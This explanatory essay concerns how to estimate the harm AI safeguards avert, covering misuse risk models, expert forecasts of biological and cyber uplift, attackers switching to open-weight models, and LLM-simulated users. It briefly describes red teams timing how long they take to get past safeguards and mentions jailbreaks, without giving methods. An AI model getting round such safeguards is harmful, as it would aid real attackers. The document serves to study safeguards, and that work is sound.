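Nobody can run a trial of real attacks, so researchers build models of them. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, compare the risk in three situations: no AI assistant, an assistant without safeguards, and an assistant with them. In each, the expected yearly damage is:

**risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success**

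An attempt's chance of success depends on how long someone works on it, and the model averages this chance over the amounts of time that different people are willing to spend. The model treats safeguards as lost time. A red team paid to get past the safeguards tries to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. A second red team estimates how much time an attacker would lose to account bans.

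In an invented example, 50 people a year attempt an attack, and each spends 100 days on it. Their chance of success is 1% without AI and 3% with unguarded AI. With guarded AI, they spend 40 days getting past the safeguards, and the remaining 60 days of work with the AI give them a 1.5% chance. The expected number of successes a year is then 0.5 without AI, 1.5 with unguarded AI and 0.75 with guarded AI. Clymer and colleagues want to know whether an assistant is safe enough to release, so their model would give the 0.25 successes a year that guarded AI adds compared with no AI. The effect of the safeguards is the 0.75 successes a year they avert compared with unguarded AI.

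The model assumes, among other things, that the number of attempts is fixed and that AI affects risk only by saving time. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model and accept that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. Cautious assumptions work for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but they can overstate how much harm the safeguards avert. If the developer cautiously assumes 100 attempts a year, the safeguards seem to avert 1.5 successes instead of 0.75. Using a red team more skilled than real attackers understates the harm averted, because it makes the safeguards look weaker than they are.

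Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing to espionage. Each risk model multiplies the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success. An attacker has to get through every stage, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. The numbers for a world without AI come from security companies, government agencies, news reports and past cases. An expert reviewed each risk model. To add AI, people estimate how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular benchmark tasks.

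Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. It required about 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other scenarios the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts. In the ransomware scenario, which has both sets of estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts therefore expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

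In two of the nine scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, whose ranges were often narrower than those for a world without AI. Narrowing a range with a long upper tail lowers its mean even if the median stays the same. In the invented chain, for example, it would bring the mean of 405 closer to the median of 300. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

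By itself, their model can't estimate the effect of a safeguard, because it assumes that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adds a multiplier for access. The multiplier is 1 when anyone can use the AI through a public service, is less than 1 when access is restricted, and can be more than 1 when anyone can download and modify the AI.

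| Where the numbers come from | Clymer and colleagues | Murray and colleagues | Anterola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Experts | Records and past cases, then experts' estimates of AI's effect | The researchers' own assumptions |
| Chance of success | Experts, helped by tests of the AI's abilities | The same, for each stage of an attack | Earlier expert estimates, a simulated attack on a company network and the researchers' assumptions |
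| Damage | Experts | The same, per attack | An outside estimate of global cybercrime losses, divided among kinds of attack by assumption |
| Effect of safeguards | Time a red team needs to get past them | Not included | The researchers' own assumptions |

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate that restrictions would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year in harm.

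The 1.5% is a target, and nobody has shown that any company's restrictions achieve it. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is strongest for total cybercrime losses and weakest for the effect of access restrictions, which matters most for judging a safety measure. To measure that effect, an auditor would need to know how often identity checks let the wrong people through and how often attackers get past monitoring. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number.

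### Asking experts about harm that has never happened

If a harm has never occurred, there is no past rate to use, so someone has to judge how likely it is. The case for asking experts is that companies and governments already make such judgements, usually without stating them, when they decide what to release or restrict. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, and point out that nuclear power and aviation moved from qualitative to quantitative risk assessment for similar reasons. They used a version of the Delphi method, which tries to pool what a group knows without letting one person dominate. Their nine experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed their reasons and then revised their answers.

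The objection to these judgements is that they can be badly wrong, and there is usually no way to check them when the harm has never occurred. The laboratory trial offered a rare chance to do so. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them, including 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

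| Median prediction of the share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Everyone (77, including 30 biosecurity experts) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

With so few successes, the true rates could be anywhere from about 2% to 15% in the internet group and 1% to 13% in the AI group. The overall forecast of 12% for the internet group may therefore have been about right, but the forecast of 27% for the AI group was clearly too high.

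The virologists did worst at forecasting the success rates. But the third link of the harm chain depends on the ratio between the groups' rates, and the ratio of the virologists' medians was closest to the trial's. This may be luck, since there were only 17 virologists, and a ratio of two medians can differ from the ratio a typical virologist had in mind. Still, this one test doesn't show that general forecasters should supply every input.

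Experts have also erred in the other direction. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. People seem to have underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory, so raising or lowering all their forecasts would not correct both errors.

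In the same survey, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Even with that AI capability, it fell back to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

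If the forecast is taken literally, these measures would reduce the risk by 0.85 percentage points, which means at least 850 fewer expected deaths that year. But the forecast combines AI safeguards with DNA screening, so it doesn't give a separate estimate for the AI safeguards. It also depends on a level of AI assistance far beyond anything Hong and colleagues observed.

Experts' forecasts also suggest that simply multiplying the links in a harm chain can mislead. Parry and colleagues asked what would follow if a later trial found that AI raised novices' success fivefold, from 5% to 25%. The median forecast of epidemic risk roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%, whereas multiplying the whole 0.3% by five would give 1.5%. One reason may be that the forecasts also covered laboratory accidents and skilled attackers, so better help for novices would leave much of the risk unchanged.

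The forecasters' estimates of epidemic risk moved closer together after they learned the trial's results and saw one another's predictions. They may have learned something, or they may only have moved towards the group, as people tend to do. Close agreement among experts is therefore weak evidence that their middle estimate is right.

Expert estimates are more useful for comparing measures than for judging whether any of them is worth its cost. If one safeguard halves the chance that a certain kind of attack succeeds and another cuts that chance by a quarter, the first averts twice as much harm, however many attacks there are and however much damage each one does. Errors in estimating those two quantities therefore don't affect the comparison, but they do matter when a company is deciding whether to spend $3 million on the better safeguard. If the experts have overestimated the number of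 attacks by a factor of ten, the company will pay ten times as much per averted attack as it expects.

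## How users, attackers and growth react to a measure

People respond to safety measures. Users who feel protected may take more risks, attackers may move to another system, and a product that seems safer may attract more use. The harm chain left out these responses. It used the same number of conversations with or without the measure, and the same 2% share of harmful responses that people act on.

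### Car safety rules and riskier driving

The best-known argument that people offset safety measures comes from the economist Sam Peltzman. After American regulators began requiring safety features in new cars, Peltzman (1975) argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* that these features made accidents less dangerous to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. He concluded that the rules saved people inside cars, but that additional deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars offset this gain.

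Peltzman based this on trends in published death figures and on economic and other variables, so his result depends on how well those variables predict what would have happened without the rules. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cites other research in which seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among occupants. That alone doesn't refute Peltzman, since the extra deaths he claimed were outside the car. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) is stronger evidence against his conclusion. It also used time series and found some offsetting behaviour, but the direct benefits of the safety devices were much larger.

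Later studies found the same behaviour in particular settings. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, drivers with anti-lock brakes tended to follow the car in front more closely. A 2010 study of NASCAR races found that compulsory head-and-neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, while accidents per race rose.

A traffic-safety chapter on the website Science Serving Society recommends the term "human behavior feedback" over "risk compensation", because people's reactions vary more widely than the second term implies. A simple way to express the feedback is:

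**actual effect = effect if behaviour stayed the same × (1 + f)**

If nobody reacts, f is 0. If people's reactions cancel the whole benefit, f is −1, and below −1 the measure does more harm than good. A positive f means people become more careful, as when a warning prompts them to check an answer.

In the invented example, the assistant without the measure gives 90,000 harmful responses a quarter, which lead to 900 harmful events. With the measure, it gives 60,000. If users still act on 2% of these responses, there are 600 events. If users trust the assistant more and act on 2.5%, there are 750 events and f is −0.5. If they act on 3%, there are 900 events, so the measure prevents none. A trial that counted only harmful responses would show a one-third reduction in all three cases.

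There seems to be no published estimate of f for a chatbot safeguard. A laboratory study could easily miss the effect, because participants lose nothing if they trust a bad answer. A live trial could miss it too, because if the company announces the safeguard, users who don't have it may also become less careful. Comparing the two groups would then understate how much the safeguard changes users' behavior.

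### Where blocked attackers go

People who misuse AI can switch to other models, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that safeguards on these models are much easier to remove. Many users lack the skill or motive to remove them, but determined attackers may have both. Open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A safeguard on a company's newest model may therefore prevent a lot of misuse at first and much less once a similar open-weight model exists.

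The amount of misuse averted depends on how many attackers move and how well they do afterwards:

**misuse averted = misuse blocked × (1 − share that moves × relative success elsewhere)**

Suppose a safety measure blocks 30,000 harmful responses to attackers in a quarter. If attackers take 60% of those requests to an open model, and it answers three-quarters of them, they still get 13,500 harmful responses, so the measure prevents 16,500. The company logs 30,000 blocked responses whether or not attackers switch models.

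Open models leave few records of misuse because their developers can't monitor how people use them or trace abuse back to its source, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains. An analyst may have to look for indirect signs, such as activity on forums where people share the results. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did this for sexual deepfakes. They found the increases in posting described earlier and, in some cases, new contributors, who could have moved from the closed site or been new to deepfakes.

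The harm chain already includes a 50% factor for harm that would have happened anyway. If that factor includes attackers who would use another AI model, also subtracting displaced misuse would count those attackers twice.

### When a safer product grows faster

The third reaction, faster growth, can cause a measure that reduces harm per conversation to increase total harm. Suppose the hypothetical assistant starts with 300 million conversations a quarter. Without the measure, it gives 30 harmful responses per 100,000 conversations, and use grows by 20% a quarter. With the measure, the rate is 20 per 100,000, but use grows by 50% a quarter because schools and businesses are more willing to adopt it.

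| Quarter (invented) | Conversations without the measure | Conversations with it | Harmful responses without it | Harmful responses with it | Running total without it | Running total with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 million | 300 million | 90,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| 2 | 360 million | 450 million | 108,000 | 90,000 | 198,000 | 150,000 |
| 3 | 432 million | 675 million | 129,600 | 135,000 | 327,600 | 285,000 |
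| 4 | 518 million | 1,013 million | 155,520 | 202,500 | 483,120 | 487,500 |

From the third quarter, the assistant produces more harmful responses with the measure than without it, and by the fourth, the running total is higher too. A company that evaluated the measure after six months would report that the measure had averted 48,000 harmful responses, but after a year it would find that the measure had added 4,380.

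Without the measure the rate is 1.5 times as high, and with it use grows 1.25 times as fast each quarter, so quarterly harm crosses over when:

**1.25^t = 1.5, or t = ln 1.5 / ln 1.25 ≈ 1.8 quarters after the start**

No product can grow by 50% a quarter for long, so the long-run result depends on whether the measure creates lasting extra use or only brings it forward. Suppose the assistant is capped at 1 billion conversations a quarter, and reaches that cap in the fourth quarter with the measure and in the eighth without it. The running total of harmful responses is higher with the measure in the fourth and fifth quarters, but lower from the sixth. Once both versions reach the cap, the measure prevents 100,000 harmful responses every quarter.

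The extra conversations, 827 million over the year in the original model, also have benefits. If one in 100 harmful responses leads to a harmful event, as in the harm chain, the 4,380 additional harmful responses cause about 44 events. If a conversation is worth five cents to the user on average, the extra use is worth about $41 million, or $940,000 per additional event, which is more than the damage most harmful events do.

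The comparison is less favourable in the fourth quarter alone, when the extra use brings benefits of about $53,000 per additional harmful event. If use with the measure kept growing faster, this figure would fall towards $25,000, the value of the 500,000 conversations it takes to produce one harmful event. If the average event does more than $25,000 of damage, the protected assistant does more harm than good, and growth increases the net harm. The company should then limit use but keep the measure, because removing it would make every conversation more dangerous.

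The result can reverse again if some of the extra use comes from another assistant. In the fourth quarter there are 494 million extra conversations and 46,980 extra harmful responses. If half of those conversations would otherwise have taken place on the rival assistant, at a rate of 50 harmful responses per 100,000 conversations, users avoid about 123,500 harmful responses there, and the measure prevents about 76,500 on balance. At that rate, the measure reduces harm that quarter if more than about 19% of the extra use comes from the rival. If the rival's rate were 10 per 100,000, the measure would still increase harm even if half of the extra use came from the rival.

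A measure can also reduce use. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found that some teenagers left Character.AI partly because they thought it had become too censored. Whether this reduced harm depends on what they did instead, since some may have moved to a laxer chatbot.

### Simulating the users

All of these calculations rely on guesses about how people will react. Researchers can use agent-based simulation to try to derive those reactions from the behaviour of many simulated people, called agents. In older simulations, programmers wrote the rules that agents follow. In newer ones, a language model generates each agent's actions. The researcher gives the model a profile, such as an age and a personality, shows it what that person would see, and asks what the person would do. Each agent's actions change what the others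 see next. The researcher runs the simulation with and without a measure and compares the results.

Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, built a simulated social network. They compared pairs of runs that started with the same agents, topics and random seed, with moderation in only one of them. Their strictest rule, which banned an agent after its second toxic message, roughly halved total toxicity. It also removed 45% of all content, so the average toxicity of what remained fell by only about an eighth. Most of the drop in total toxicity came from there being less content, much as suspending a chatbot reduces harm by reducing use.

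Rule-based simulations can also show how reactions weaken a measure. Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, simulated Italian Twitter discussions about COVID-19 vaccines and estimated the effect of banning the five users who seemed to spread the most misinformation. They first ran the simulation without a ban and deleted the five users' later posts from the results. They then banned the users during the run, so that everyone else could react. The remaining users partly filled the gap by sharing other unreliable posts. This erased about 21% of the reduction expected from the first estimate (f = −0.21) with the best method of choosing whom to ban, and 12% with the second-best.

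The simulation matched real Twitter data well when the researchers deleted top spreaders from both. But Twitter hadn't banned those people, so this check couldn't show whether real users would have filled the gap as much as the simulated users did. The simulated users also can't open new accounts, which a banned person might do right away.

### Was the measure necessary, and was it enough?

Suppose a simulation shows that a measure reduces harm. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing the result with two probabilities, adapted from research on whether climate change caused particular weather events. Let p₁ be the probability of harm when a suspected cause is present, and p₀ the probability when it is absent.

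**probability of necessity = 1 − p₀ / p₁**

**probability of sufficiency = 1 − (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)**

The first is the chance that the harm would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The second is the chance that adding the cause would have produced harm, given that neither occurred.

One example is a bot that replies to the first rude message in an online discussion to calm people down. The suspected cause of severe harassment is the absence of the bot. In an imagined simulation of 1,000 discussions under each condition, 30% turn into severe harassment without the bot and 8% with it. The probability of necessity is 1 − 0.08/0.30 = 0.73, so the bot would have prevented about 73% of the harassment cases that occurred without it. The probability of sufficiency is 1 − 0.70/0.92 = 0.24, so about 24% of the discussions that stayed civil with the bot would have turned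 into severe harassment without it.

The formulas assume exogeneity and monotonicity. Exogeneity means that there are no confounders, which holds in a simulation because the researcher decides when to add the bot. Monotonicity means that the cause never has the opposite effect, so here the bot must never provoke harassment. That is doubtful, since some people may find an automated message about manners patronising. If the bot does provoke some people, the formulas give only lower bounds. In the example, the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0.73 to 1, and the probability of sufficiency from 0.24 to 0.33. The bot might prevent 22 cases of harassment per 100 discussions and cause none, or prevent 30 and cause 8.

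Goyal and colleagues suggest that moderators use necessity to diagnose particular incidents and that platform designers use sufficiency to choose policies. Sufficiency is a poor guide to policy when harms are rare. For the invented assistant, with rates of 30 and 20 per 100,000, the probability of necessity is 0.33 but the probability of sufficiency is only 0.0001. Nearly every conversation would have been harmless without the measure, so sufficiency will be tiny for almost any safeguard against a rare harm, including one that prevents thousands of deaths. A company would do better to choose policies by the number of harmful events they avert.

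More importantly, both probabilities describe the simulator. If the simulated agents forgive rudeness more easily than real people do, 0.73 is correct for the agents but may be badly wrong for people. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend saying that every such result holds "in simulation".

### Checking simulations against real people

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run it on a measure whose real effect researchers already know, without including that effect in its input. Goyal and colleagues suggest using past bans and other moderation on sites such as Reddit. Even if the simulated effects are the wrong size, the simulator may still rank measures correctly, which would help a company decide which to test on people first.

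Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, made one such comparison with 13,835 simulated Twitter users. They added news posts to the users' feeds and compared the results with an earlier experiment in which real people saw more news on YouTube. For each percentage point of news added, the share of news in the simulated users' activity rose by 1.33 points with two extra posts and 1.11 points with four, compared with 1.36 points for real people. The close match is encouraging, but it may be partly luck, because the simulated users were liking and sharing posts while the real people were watching videos.

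Moving news to the top of the feed had a much larger simulated effect, but nobody has checked this result against a comparable human study. The effect may come from how language models process a feed. In the group with unmodified feeds, 70% of the agents' actions involved the first three of 40 posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, while a language model receives the whole feed as one long text.

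Language models that imitate people's answers well can still mispredict how people react to a change. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models imitate 59,508 participants in an experiment on climate messages across 62 countries. The models' errors were 1.07 times those of simple regressions when predicting individual answers, but 2.10 times when predicting the messages' effects. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases.

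The models were worst at predicting what people actually did. Belief in climate change and action on it correlated at only 0.11 among the real participants, compared with 0.39 in one set of simulated answers, so the simulated people acted on their beliefs much more consistently. This is a serious weakness for evaluating safety measures, since someone who says they would check a chatbot's medical advice may not do it. The three models were small and are now old, so newer ones may do better.

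A simulation may also show effects that don't exist. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison with 156 published studies, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none. Some of those human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, though that is unlikely to explain such a high figure. Tests of a simulator should therefore include measures known to have had no effect.

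Simulated customers have similar problems. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in 165 customer-service tasks. On a 100-point index of resemblance to real users, the best model scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated customers were too cooperative and rarely got frustrated, which made the AI agent serving them look more successful than it was. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), switching only the model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points. If a safety measure seems to work with one set of simulated users but not another, the company has learned little about its real users.

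Hullman and colleagues prefer to combine a large simulation with a smaller experiment on people. In its simplest form, the correction is:

**corrected effect = simulated effect in the large group + (real effect − simulated effect in the small group)**

Suppose a simulation of 100,000 users predicts that a measure will raise use by 40%. In a randomised trial with 2,000 real users, use rises by 25%, while a simulation of the same 2,000 people predicts 38%. The simulator is 13 points too high for this group, and subtracting 13 points from 40% gives a corrected estimate of 27%. If both groups represent the same population, this correction removes the simulator's average bias. The corrected estimate is more precise than the trial's only if the simulator predicts individual behaviour reasonably well.

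This could work for ordinary users, but it is much harder to do with attackers. A company can't recruit a random sample of people who plan to misuse its model, and those who switch to an open-weight model rarely tell anyone whether they succeeded.
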